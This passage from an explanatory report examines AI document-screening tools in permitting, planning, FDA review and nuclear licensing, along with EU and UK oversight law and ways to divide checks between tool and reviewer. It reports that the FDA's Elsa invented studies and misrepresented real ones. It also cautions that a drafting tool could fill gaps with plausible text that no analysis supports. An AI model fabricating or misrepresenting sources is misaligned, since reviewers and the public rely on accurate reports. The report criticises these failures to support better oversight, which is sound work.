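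The most independent figure from Honolulu is for the whole permit system. Honolulu Civil Beat, a local news organisation, found that the median wait for a new building permit was 2.5 months from August through April, 40 percent less than a year earlier. The city introduced a new online permit platform, HNL Build, in the same overhaul, so this figure doesn't isolate CivCheck's effect. In an anonymous survey soon after HNL Build launched, more than 150 employees, about half the staff, gave almost entirely negative feedback, and many wanted the old system back. Their complaints were about the platform, so they aren't evidence against CivCheck.

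Takeuchi Apuna told Honolulu's vendor from the outset that the city did not want to replace staff. She also told Sequeira that AI doesn't necessarily catch the grey areas, where a proposal meets the basic requirements on paper but the site is unusual or the project would affect neighbours. Planners are supposed to spend the time they save on these cases and on meetings with applicants. The reported results include no figure showing whether they have done so, though this would be easy to record.

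### Seattle's pilot and Denver's contract

Seattle tested CivCheck and published figures on both accuracy and time savings. Sequeira reports that the tool was 87 percent accurate on completeness checks and 92 percent on design compliance checks. Intake review took about half as many days on average, and correction cycles fell by 35 percent. City officials considered the tool promising but were not ready to adopt it fully, and in June 2026 they were still looking into funding and logistical support.

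These are the most useful figures for CivCheck so far, although they don't separate false flags from misses. If the 87 percent applies to individual items and errors are independent, about three in four applications with ten items would contain at least one wrong answer. The higher figure for design compliance doesn't necessarily mean the tool is better at the harder task, because accuracy also depends on how many of the criteria were met.

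Officials in Denver presented the tool with more confidence. In Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract*, Robert Peek of the city's permitting office says the technology is not experimental and cites "99% alignment with reviewer expectations" and a reduction of up to 70 percent in reviewer time in other places that use AI for intake. He lists Seattle among those places. "Alignment with expectations" is ambiguous, and without the number of cases or the rule for counting agreement, readers cannot compare the 99 percent with Seattle's 87 and 92 percent.

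The city council approved a five-year contract in March for about $4.6 million, and officials expected the tool to go live in the autumn. Applicants will upload their construction drawings, see possible deficiencies and correct them before submitting. A permit review technician will then evaluate the application, and city agency staff will still do the final review.

Denver receives nearly 1,000 applications a month and accepts about 37 percent the first time, according to Sequeira, or 38 percent according to Colorado Politics. The target is 80 percent. On 1,000 applications, that would reduce the number returned from about 630 to 200. The aim is sensible, but the city decides what to accept, so it could also reach 80 percent by becoming less strict. Counting the defects staff find after acceptance would show whether the increase came from better applications or weaker checks.

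Flor Alvidrez cast the only vote against the contract. She was concerned about the inaccuracy of AI systems in general, and said local architects and developers had told her that AI might not be ready for complex zoning codes and the conditions of particular sites. The tests on drawings described earlier partly support her concern, since models still misread much of what a plan shows. The city says its staff check every application, but that safeguard depends on having enough staff with enough time.

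Denver is introducing the tool while shrinking a department that works with the permitting office. The Community Planning and Development Department had 310 budgeted positions in 2025 and 251 in 2026, a cut of 19 percent. Colorado Politics links the city's layoffs to a $250 million deficit, so there is no reason to think the tool caused them.

Peek says saving even 5 to 10 minutes per application would be a huge help. Across 1,000 applications a month, that is 83 to 167 hours, roughly the work of half to one full-time employee. If each of the 430 avoided returns saved another hour, the total would still be under 600 hours, or the work of fewer than four employees. Many of the 59 lost positions probably had little to do with checking permits, so the hours saved can't be compared directly with the positions lost. Even so, the expected savings are too small for the city to assume that the tool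 has replaced the lost capacity.

Cyrus Symoom, co-chief executive of Clariti Software, which acquired CivCheck, told Sequeira that the tool is only a fact-checker and that if it makes a mistake, the planner is responsible for checking the information properly. This divides responsibility clearly, but Green criticises arrangements in which a reviewer takes the blame for errors that she may have had little chance of catching. A city that accepts this arrangement needs to know how many files each planner can check properly.

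Los Angeles and Baltimore have also introduced AI permit tools, and CivCheck says it is working with more than 20 cities, some of them still at the pilot stage. Louisville is testing a tool with a small group of builders and expects it to halve avoidable resubmissions. A new federal housing law provides $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permits, and the housing department is offering grants of up to $3 million for automated building code systems. This would be a good time to attach reporting conditions to the money.

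### PlanAssist in England

PlanAssist goes further than a checklist tool because it also drafts the council officer's assessment. It handles householder applications, which people in England make to extend a house or convert a loft. MHCLG, the housing ministry, is paying for it under an £8.2 million contract with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty. Trials began in May 2026. The UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* reported in June that Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils were testing an early version.

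The Spanish newspaper OKdiario gives an account of the tool's steps in OKdiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*:

1. It checks that the applicant has supplied all the documents and drawings.
2. It looks for restrictions on the site, such as orders that protect particular trees.
3. It compares the proposal with local and national planning rules.
4. It searches for objections from neighbours.
5. It writes a report with citations, which the officer can edit before making a decision.

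The first step is an ordinary completeness check. The third can require judgement, for example about whether an extension would take too much light from the house next door. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) says that officers will continue to balance competing considerations and weigh the effect on people's homes. However, the tool gives the officer an initial assessment along with the facts, and automation bias is most likely when she sees a suggested answer before she begins to weigh anything herself.

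The same post gives "near instant processing for routine decisions" as a long-term goal and says that a human officer will always be involved. These commitments are hard to reconcile, because an officer who approves a report almost instantly hasn't had time to check it.

#### The reported results

On 30 October 2026, according to OKdiario, the ministry announced that 12 more councils would join, bringing the total to 15. They include Bristol, Newcastle and Westminster, and will start in three groups during a 12-month trial on live applications. In June, MHCLG Digital expected to add nine councils if the first phase showed clear benefits, and the government had mentioned up to ten in its press release. The government now hopes to offer PlanAssist throughout England before the end of 2027, though councils won't have to use it.

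According to the announcement, the tool reduced the time officers spent assessing householder applications by 58 percent, and officers approved more than 70 percent of its reports without changes. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, describe the time saving as "up to 58%". OKdiario noticed that Google DeepMind uses "up to" in one paragraph and calls 58 percent the average in another. For example, if the three councils had saved 58, 30 and 20 percent, the average would have been only 36 percent.

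OKdiario also found that neither the ministry nor the company had disclosed how many applications they analysed, how they measured the saving or how many errors the system made. Nobody had published an independent evaluation, and all the figures came from the project's backers. The full evaluation of Extract, which MHCLG pointed readers to in June, would be a good model.

#### From officer time to waiting time

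The 58 percent reduction is in the officer's working time, but applicants care about how long they wait for a decision. In June, Google DeepMind (2026) gave the goal as halving decision times, and the government wants to cut the average case from eight weeks to four. If an officer spends six hours assessing an application, a 58 percent reduction saves about three and a half hours, less than half a working day out of eight weeks.

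The indirect effect could be much larger. An officer who needs 58 percent less time per case can handle 2.4 times as many cases in the same hours, which would quickly shorten a queue. But if the delay comes from a consultation period, a missing drawing or a site visit, faster assessment won't help much. The government could show where the delay comes from by publishing how long applications spend at each stage.

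The possible national saving is also uncertain. According to the government's press release, householder applications are nearly 70 percent of all planning applications. MHCLG Digital describes them as around 70 percent of an officer's workload. Both can be right only if householder applications take about as much officer time, on average, as other applications. If they are 70 percent of applications but only 40 percent of the hours, a 58 percent saving on them would free 23 percent of officers' time, rather than the 41 percent implied by MHCLG Digital's figure.

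#### Why unchanged reports can still be wrong

Officers change a report when they notice something they dislike. Some changes correct errors, while others are about wording. An officer can also accept a wrong report because she has not noticed the error. The same acceptance rate can therefore come from tools of very different quality, as in this invented comparison of 100 reports from each of two tools:

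| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 80 | 60 |
| Reports with an error | 20 | 40 |
| Errors that the officer notices and corrects | 10 | 10 |
| Correct reports that the officer rewords | 18 | 18 |
| Reports accepted unchanged | 72 | 72 |
| Errors among the unchanged reports | 10 | 30 |

Both tools have an acceptance rate of 72 percent, but Tool B leaves three times as many errors in the final reports. The time saving doesn't help distinguish the tools, because officers who check less carefully work faster and accept more reports. The fact that officers leave over 70 percent of drafts unchanged is good evidence that they find the drafts usable, and the government could reasonably say so.

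It also matters which reports are wrong. According to OKdiario, Google DeepMind says householder applications are usually simple to approve, so a tool could be right most of the time and still miss many of the few that the council should refuse. A fair test would report results for those applications separately and have officers assess some applications before they see the draft.

The 12-month trial is a better opportunity to measure PlanAssist's effect than the first phase was. The new councils will start in three groups, so those still waiting can be compared with those that have begun. A difference in decision times or later corrections will be much easier to attribute to PlanAssist if the ministry decides the order by lot. If the keenest councils go first, their enthusiasm may account for some of the difference.

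#### Fewer people between the draft and the decision

New rules took effect on 31 October 2026, a day after the ministry's announcement. They limit elected councillors' ability to bring an application before a planning committee, so officers decide more cases themselves. In *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* (2026), the Local Government Association, which represents councils, asks the government to review the change in 2027 instead of 2028. The request is about local democracy and doesn't mention AI. But committee members might also notice a mistake in a report, and many householder cases will no longer go before them.

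Neighbours' objections need particular care because they often contain facts that the plans do not. A letter might mention a window that the applicant left off the drawing, and a summary could reduce this to "concerns about privacy". *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026) reports a growing number of objections written with AI, often very long and with factual errors, which encourages offices to use AI to summarise them. It also describes guidance from the Planning Inspectorate, which decides appeals and examines major projects. Since September 2026, councils that use AI to summarise representations in these cases must still supply the originals. A council could apply the same rule to its own decisions and link each point in the summary to the original letter.

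The London Assembly announced in November that its planning committee would continue investigating the use of AI in planning (*AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs*, 2026). The committee could ask the London councils in the trial for the missing counts.

### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA introduced Elsa, a language-model assistant for its own staff, in June 2025. The agency said employees were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and choose which facilities to inspect first. It also said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels.

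In July 2025, CNN reported that current and former FDA officials found Elsa useful for meeting notes, summaries and email templates. Elsa could not then access many of the documents that companies submit, so it was of little use for the central work of a drug review, such as checking an application against the FDA's filing checklist. The announcement and the staff accounts could both be accurate if a few teams used Elsa for protocols while most people used it for office work, but the FDA did not publish figures on how often staff used it for each.

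Employees also told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could invent information.

Making Elsa optional lets employees who distrust it avoid using it, but does not prevent others from trusting it too much. Software can find studies that Elsa has invented, but a person has to read the real studies it cites to check whether it has misrepresented them.

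The staff accounts show that these errors happened, but not how often. They also describe Elsa in its first two months, and the FDA may have since changed the model or the documents it can use. To know how reliable the tool is now, a drug company or patient would need a recent test on real review tasks that reports the number of errors.

### Drafting nuclear licence applications

In nuclear licensing, AI has helped write documents that a regulator will later examine. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a 2026 demonstration in which a US Department of Energy team used AI to turn an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licence application. The department says this took one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. Two national laboratories, Microsoft and the company Everstar took part, as did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission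 (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors.

The department's comparison covers only drafting. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each page against the original analysis, checking 208 pages would take about 35 hours, or most of a working week. The tool would still save substantial time. But FedScoop reports neither the checking time nor the number of errors, so the one-day figure doesn't show how much sooner a reliable application would be ready.

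Converting a document is also easier than writing a safety case from nothing, because engineers have already done the analysis. The difficult parts are where the licence application requires something the original lacks. A good tool would list these gaps and leave them empty. Filling them with plausible text would make the document more complete but also more dangerous, because the reviewer might not realise that no analysis supported the added text.

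The NRC's public comments have been cautious. According to FedScoop, its technology officials have compared adopting AI to needing a designated driver after a night out. Nicholas Buggs, its chief enterprise architect, says that subject experts are present "the whole time" and always validate the outputs. This procedure is sensible, but his statement is general and doesn't report what the experts found. Taking part in the demonstration will have taught the NRC something about how such applications are produced. It also gives the agency a reason to have people who were not involved examine any application written this way.

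#### Is writing the document part of the safety work?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra object to this use of AI in *Fission for Algorithms*, a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They argue that licensing is a process of reasoning about safety, and that the documents matter because producing them makes people work through that reasoning. On this view, a tool that drafts the documents also removes some of the safety work.

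In a hypothetical case, an engineer has to explain how a reactor stays cool if its main pump fails. She writes that two backup pumps will take over, and then has to state where each gets its power. She looks this up and finds that both depend on the same electrical panel, so one fire could disable them together. A language model could write a fluent section about two backup pumps without anyone looking at the panel, and the text might still satisfy every item on a checklist.

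The developers say AI takes over the repetitive writing while experts remain responsible for the analysis and check the result. Rian Bahran, a deputy assistant secretary at the Energy Department, says the technology could change how companies prepare their submissions while upholding the highest safety standards. The demonstration fits the developers' account fairly well because it started from a completed safety analysis, and an engineer is unlikely to learn much about the equipment by copying settled results into another format.

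The two sides mainly disagree about whether checking a finished draft leads people to the same discoveries as writing one. Khlaaf and Guerra have a strong point, since a reviewer can confirm that each sentence matches its source without asking the questions an engineer would have to ask when writing the draft. The experiments on automated advice also give reason to doubt that experts will catch all of the tool's errors. But none of those experiments compared engineers who wrote a safety case with engineers who reviewed an AI draft, so the size of the loss is unknown.

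A developer could run that comparison by giving two groups of engineers the same reactor design with several hidden weaknesses. One group would write the safety case, the other would check an AI draft, and the developer would count how many weaknesses each group found. Until such results exist, it is safer to use AI to convert and format analyses that engineers have completed, and to have people write the sections where the safety reasoning is new.

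### What an office should publish

An office that publishes only its time savings leaves out any errors that may have come with them. techUK's *From AI pilot to operational use*, a guest article by a company that built a contract analysis tool for Surrey County Council, sensibly advises teams to check three things before expanding a tool's use: what it missed, which findings people had to correct and how much effort the review took. The article doesn't give these figures for Surrey, although the tool analysed thousands of contracts.

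Five measures would cover most of what applicants and the public need to know:

| Measure | What to publish | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Unmet criteria that people found in a random sample of unflagged items, with the size of the sample | Reviewers may overlook the same defects as the tool |
| False flags | The number per application and as a share of all flags | Applicants may comply with a false flag without reporting it |
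| Overrides | The number and the reasons, for each criterion and in both directions | Reviewers may accept wrong findings to save time |
| Later corrections | Errors that came to light after the decision, for instance through inspections, complaints or appeals | Some defects take years to appear |
| Total time to decision | The time from the applicant's first use of the tool to the final decision, including time spent on corrections | The office may start the clock too late |

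The override rate and the number of misses found in unflagged items are most informative together. Suppose an office's override rate falls from 12 percent of flags to 4 percent within a year, while the misses that reviewers find in samples of 400 unflagged items rise from 3 in the first quarter to 14 in the last. The tool has probably become worse and the reviewers less critical, but an office that looked only at the override rate could conclude that the tool had improved.

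False flags are harder to count when the tool runs before submission, as CivCheck does. If a false flag leads an applicant to redraw a staircase that already met the code, the city may never see the flag. The tool could include a button for disputing flags, and the city could check a random sample of the flags that applicants accepted. For that check, the city would need both the original and the corrected drawings.

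Later corrections take time to accumulate, but they are the only measure in the table that can reveal defects both the tool and the reviewer missed. The office should compare them with corrections to decisions made before it had the tool, over the same length of time after each decision. If inspectors have had three years to find faults in buildings approved before the tool and only three months for those approved since, the new system will look better regardless of its quality.

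Total time needs the most careful definition. Denver has promised to complete its permit reviews within 180 days of receiving an application, and may refund up to $10,000 if it takes longer. The 180 days don't include time an applicant spends correcting plans in CivCheck before submitting them. Suppose an application used to take 60 days after submission, including 20 days in which the applicant made corrections. If the applicant now spends 25 days on corrections before submission and the city takes 30 days afterward, the official time has halved, but the applicant has saved only 5 days. Takeuchi Apuna estimates that applicants account for at least half the time in Honolulu's process, so total time should include the time they spend on corrections before submission.

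Delay also does harm, so an office shouldn't be suspicious of every time saving. Sequeira cites research on Los Angeles apartment projects from 2010 to 2022, which estimated that cutting approval times by 25 percent could have increased the rate of housing production by almost 24 percent. An office with reliable figures on both speed and errors can decide whether a large gain in speed justifies a small increase in errors.

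The office should report the number of reviewers and the number of files each one handles alongside these measures. If staffing falls by a fifth in the year a tool arrives, a rise in misses may come from the cuts, the tool or both. Monthly figures would help, especially if the two changes happened at different times. The office also has to start counting before it switches the tool on, because it can't reconstruct most of these numbers afterwards.

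## Checks that stay with the human reviewer

An office that knows its tool's error rates still has to decide which checks to give the tool. The law settles part of this, because some rules require that a person can overrule the software and others require an official to make the decision herself. The rest depends on which checks the tool does reliably and whether the human reviewer has the means to disagree with its results.

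### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers (usually the developers) of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The table pairs the abilities an overseer must have with examples from document screening.

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
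|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | She knows that the tool ignores drawings, and notices when it stops raising flags after an update |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She remembers that an unflagged criterion may be unmet |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can tell "missing" from "not examined" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She marks a flagged criterion as met, or reviews a file by hand |
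| Interrupt the system | She stops the tool for all files until someone has fixed the fault |

Article 26 also requires the office that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Under the AI Act, the provider must make overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects causes of the bias that lie in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. For example, a provider can print a warning on every report, but it can't stop a permit office from giving each reviewer 30 files a day. Levitina (2024) similarly finds in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that EU law doesn't do enough about the quality of oversight.

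#### When a screening tool is high-risk

Annex III of the Act contains a closed list of high-risk uses. It includes assessing whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits, deciding on admission to a school or university, and assessing a person's creditworthiness. It doesn't mention building permits, environmental project plans or medicines dossiers, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover most of the tools described so far. (Safety components of certain regulated products are also high-risk, but a document checker is rarely one of those.)

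The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. A provider can't take a tool off the list just by adding a human reviewer, because the classification depends on the tool's purpose. An entry that refers to "natural persons" doesn't cover a tool meant only for companies. Erste Bank's prototype for corporate loans would therefore not be high-risk, while a tool that assessed people's creditworthiness for personal loans would be. The draft is less clear about sole traders. It counts them as natural persons, but one of its examples excludes a credit score for an unincorporated business if the score uses only business data.

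A tool with a listed use can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The draft's examples include software that detects incomplete forms so the office can return them. A tool that scores applications or recommends an outcome in a particular case does not qualify. A tool that flags benefit claims for possible inaccuracies does not qualify either, even if a case handler investigates every flag, because the flag itself can lead to delay or refusal.

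This boundary roughly separates completeness checks from substantive checks, but many products do both. Under the draft, linked components count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a vendor can't exempt the completeness check by selling it as a separate module.

Another exemption covers tools that improve finished human work, for instance by flagging contradictions. This seems to favour having the reviewer complete her own assessment before the tool checks it. Under the draft, however, the improvement must not change anyone's rights or legal position. Finding a missed defect in a benefit claim could change the claimant's, so it is least clear that the exemption applies when the check is most useful. The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, and a final version may settle the point.

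None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to Modulos, an AI governance company, systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

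### Decisions made solely by software

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a tool is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

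Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, interprets "solely" as "without meaningful human intervention". On that reading, a decision still falls under Article 22 if a clerk clicks "approve" without opening the file.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the law, because the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the lender could not explain how the score came about.

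A similar gap could arise between a permit office and its software vendor. Suppose a tool gives each homeowner's application a "probability of refusal", and the council refuses nearly every application with a high score. The vendor's score might then count as the decision. A list of flags with page numbers resembles the SCHUFA case less, because it describes a document rather than predicting how a person will behave. It is uncertain how far the ruling extends to such flags.

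In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that let organisations use software to make significant decisions in more situations, although strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The officer's sign-off in PlanAssist therefore keeps a decision outside these rules only if her involvement is meaningful.

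Both sets of rules protect living people, so a company's application usually falls outside them. The applicant in the SCHUFA case could rely on the GDPR, and so can a sole trader or a homeowner, but a construction firm with a rejected permit generally can't. The GDPR's other rules still apply to any personal data in a company's file, such as the name and qualifications of its quality assurance manager.

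### The official's own judgement

Public law gives companies some protection by requiring the official with the power to decide to exercise it herself. In England, the gravel company H. Lavender & Son won a case on this point in 1970. The housing minister had rejected its planning appeal because his policy was to refuse gravel extraction on good farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the decision because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. A council that refused every application with a serious flag would similarly risk having its refusals quashed for letting the software decide.

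Officials can still use general rules. In a case the House of Lords decided the same year, British Oxygen had asked for a government grant towards gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, but the Board of Trade had a rule against grants for items under £25. The rule was lawful as long as the Board was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A permit office could likewise return any plan that lacks a site map, provided it considers an applicant's explanation of why a map is unnecessary.

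The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about the rates that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the official who made the decision had to consider it, because "the one who decides must hear". By analogy, a tool may sort the file for an official, but she must still consider it herself.

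This duty is hard to enforce. When the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the court said the agriculture secretary should not have been questioned about how he reached his decision. Applicants therefore depend heavily on the written reasons. The law varies between countries, and a statute can authorise automated decisions that an official would otherwise have to make.

### Official and professional guidance

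The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions by itself and arrange effective oversight. This advice resembles the SCHUFA ruling, though the paper offers no legal interpretation. The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, real power to override it, and intentions that suit the role.

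The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this into a self-assessment that includes a maximum workload for each shift, regular tests of staff without the tool, and independent review of high-stakes decisions by more than one person. The AI Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The checklist's recommendation to display confidence scores has weak support, since they made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. An office should test such a display before adopting it.

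Researchers who write systematic reviews face a similar problem, because they check large numbers of studies against fixed criteria. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) is the joint policy of four organisations in this field, including Cochrane, which is best known for reviews of medical evidence. Review authors remain responsible for the whole review and must justify each use of AI with evidence that the tool works in that context. They must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, with its version and limitations, but generally don't need to report a spelling checker.

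The EDPS focuses on the reviewer's working conditions, while Flemyng and colleagues put more emphasis on evidence about the tool. A permit office needs both, and it could also adopt the reporting rule by stating in each decision letter which tool and version it used and for which criteria.

Covidence, which sells software for systematic reviews, says it follows the joint policy. Its software can automatically remove studies that are not randomised trials, because the classifier finds more than 99 percent of the trials. But when the software extracts data from a study, it only makes suggestions for a person to verify. Matching automation to the strength of the evidence is a good principle for permit offices too.

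Even 99 percent is less safe than it sounds. If a review should include 50 trials and the tool finds each with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

or 39 percent. It also takes a large test to establish such a rate. A tool would have to find all of 299 unmet criteria, without a single miss, to show with 95 percent confidence that its sensitivity is at least 99 percent. Few offices will have that many examples of any one criterion, so they should be cautious about letting a language model settle anything serious.

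### Dividing the checks

In the table below, "settle" means that a result can stand without a person checking it, although the office still checks a sample. If the tool finds a criterion unmet, a person confirms this before the office returns the document.

| Check | The tool may settle it | The tool may assist | A person must do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of items | Whether an item with fixed wording is there | Finding an item under another name | Confirm that a serious item is missing |
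| Cross-references | Whether the cited section exists | Finding the passage it refers to | Decide whether the passage is enough |
| Arithmetic | Sums, using verified figures and a fixed rule | Extracting the figures | Decide whether it is the right calculation |
| Consistency | Whether exact entries match, such as version numbers | Finding conflicts in the text | Resolve the conflict, often with the applicant |
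| Adequacy of method | – | Finding the method and comparing it with guidance | Judge whether it suits the purpose |
| Truth of data | – | Pointing out unusual patterns | Check records or question those who did the work |
| Drawings | – | Marking exits, labels and dimensions | Read the original drawing |
| Site conditions | – | Listing what the file claims about the site | Visit, or obtain reliable evidence |
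| Exceptions and equivalents | – | Finding the request and the relevant rule | Decide whether to accept it |
| Ambiguous criteria | – | Finding earlier decisions on the same wording | Choose an interpretation |
| Final decision | – | Assembling the findings | Decide, sign and give reasons |

The tool may decide that an item with fixed wording is present, because a single genuine quotation can prove it. Absence is harder to prove, so a person confirms it when the item is serious. Software can also confirm that a cross-referenced appendix exists, but a person has to read the appendix to find out whether it contains what it is cited for.

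The office should check arithmetic with a fixed rule, not a language model's own calculation. Suppose a plan for 40 wells promises two samples from each, plus four blanks, and gives the total as 88. A program will report that the total should be 84, but it can't determine whether four blanks are enough, because that requires judging the method.

Exact entries are easy to compare, but conflicts in prose are harder to find. In the tests on Chinese national standards, even the best model found only 26 percent of the planted terminology errors. The reviewer also has to resolve any conflict the tool finds. For example, if the text describes 40 wells and the budget pays for 60, the reviewer has to ask the applicant which number is right.

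Whether a method is adequate depends on its purpose. Monthly samples may be enough to track a slow change in a river but could easily miss pollution that washes in after a storm. A tool's assessment is useful, since some models came close to the experts' scores in the AI Act test, but those models received the right passage and rule in advance.

The file alone cannot establish whether the data are true or what condition a site is in, so these checks would stay with the human reviewer in the table even if the model improved. A tool can still help, for example by pointing out that 12 supposedly separate measurements are identical to the third decimal place. The cause may be innocent, such as a copying error, but only the laboratory's records will show whether it is.

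Checks on drawings also stay with the human reviewer, because current models read printed labels well but often miscount doors and windows. If later models pass tests on an office's own drawings, the office could let the tool settle some of these checks.

Published criteria describe the usual way to meet a requirement, but many building codes also let an official approve an alternative that is equally safe. For example, a designer might propose sprinklers to compensate for an escape route that is slightly too long. A tool would be correct to flag the route's length, but the official still has to decide whether the sprinklers make up for it, and she may be the only person with the legal power to do so.

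A person should decide what ambiguous criteria mean, and the office should publish the answer. If a code requires "adequate" storage for bicycles, a language model will usually pick an interpretation and may apply it to thousands of applications. The wording of the vendor's prompt then becomes the office's policy, even though nobody with authority chose it. If the office defines "adequate" as a number, such as one space per bedroom, the tool can apply it from then on.

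A person still makes the final decision, partly for legal reasons and partly because counting passed and failed checks isn't enough to decide whether to approve a plan. A plan may be good enough to approve despite four minor defects, or it may meet every criterion and still have a problem the criteria don't cover.

### What makes the review real

A signature is weak evidence that someone has reviewed a document well. The EDPS gives the example of the Polish employment service, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers formally supervised every classification and could override it, but in practice they had little control. They had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

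The reviewer has to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer. A clerk can confirm that a quotation is on page 12, but a statistician should judge the sample size. The EDPS also recommends training staff on cases where the tool failed, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training did not prevent the bias, so an office should expect training to reduce it at best.

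An office can work out a realistic quota from how long the reviewer's checks take. If they take 95 minutes per file, a reviewer can finish four files in a seven-hour day. If her manager expects ten, she has 42 minutes for each, less than half the time she needs, but the records will still show ten human reviews.

The reviewer needs the document as the applicant submitted it, including drawings and appendices, not just the extracted text. She also needs permission to contact the applicant or request a site visit. Without it, she can't resolve questions the file leaves open.

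**Authority to override.** The EDPS says the task description should include the power to override the system, and staff should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Written authority isn't enough if managers reward something other than careful review. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to people on welfare after comparing their reported income with tax data. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume.

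Loyalty to an employer can have a similar effect. The EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than a discriminatory one's. They also tended to put the company's interests first. A permit office under pressure to clear a backlog should therefore watch for reviewers who override flags too often as well as too rarely.

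The reviewer should write a specific reason whenever she confirms or overrides a serious flag. For example, "Neither section B2 nor Appendix C gives a holding time for nitrate" shows that someone looked and gives the applicant something to answer, while "The tool found no holding time" only repeats the flag. For serious criteria that the tool marked as met, a page number and a few words are enough.

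### How an applicant contests a flag

A person's right to contest a decision is clearest when the decision is significant and software alone made it. For high-risk systems, Article 86 of the AI Act will also let affected people ask what part the system played in certain decisions. Companies have to rely mainly on ordinary appeals and on the official's duty to hear them. An office can avoid treating these groups differently by giving every applicant the same simple procedure for contesting a decision.

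The notice should include the exact criterion, the pages searched, the reason for the flag and a statement that an AI tool raised it. The applicant can then reply with a page number or a short explanation. A person who did not confirm the original flag should read the relevant part of the file before looking at the tool's finding, and then answer the applicant in writing. This may take only a few minutes if the applicant's reply is as specific as "see Appendix C, page 4".

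An application should also keep its original submission date while the office considers an objection to a flag. If contesting a flag sends the application to the back of the queue, many applicants will change a sound document instead. Where the tool runs before submission, as CivCheck does, applicants can submit their objection with the application.

The EDPS recommends feeding applicants' reports back into the system. If most objections come from large developers with consultants, the office should also check some of the uncontested flags on small applications.

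### Does this cancel the time saved?

If a person still has to judge the method, read the drawings and write down reasons, the tool's usefulness depends on how a reviewer spends her time now. The times in this invented example are in minutes per file.

| Task | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Finding items and making simple comparisons | 50 | 0 |
| Checking flags and a sample of unflagged items | 0 | 20 |
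| Judging methods, drawings and exceptions | 60 | 60 |
| Writing the decision and recording overrides | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 120 | 95 |

The tool saves 25 minutes per file, or 21 percent. If the office also dropped the third task, it could report a saving of 85 minutes, or 71 percent, but 60 of those minutes would come from not reviewing the document. The objection is right that proper review rules out the largest savings, but saving 25 minutes is still worthwhile in a busy office.

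Testing the tool takes time too. If the office spends 75 hours on tests and the tool saves 25 minutes per file, the office needs to screen 180 files to recover that time. Flemyng and colleagues advise authors to decide whether this kind of effort is worth the potential gain. It may not be for short applications. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes, including five spent finding items. If the tool saves those five minutes but handling its flags and records takes ten, the review becomes five minutes longer.

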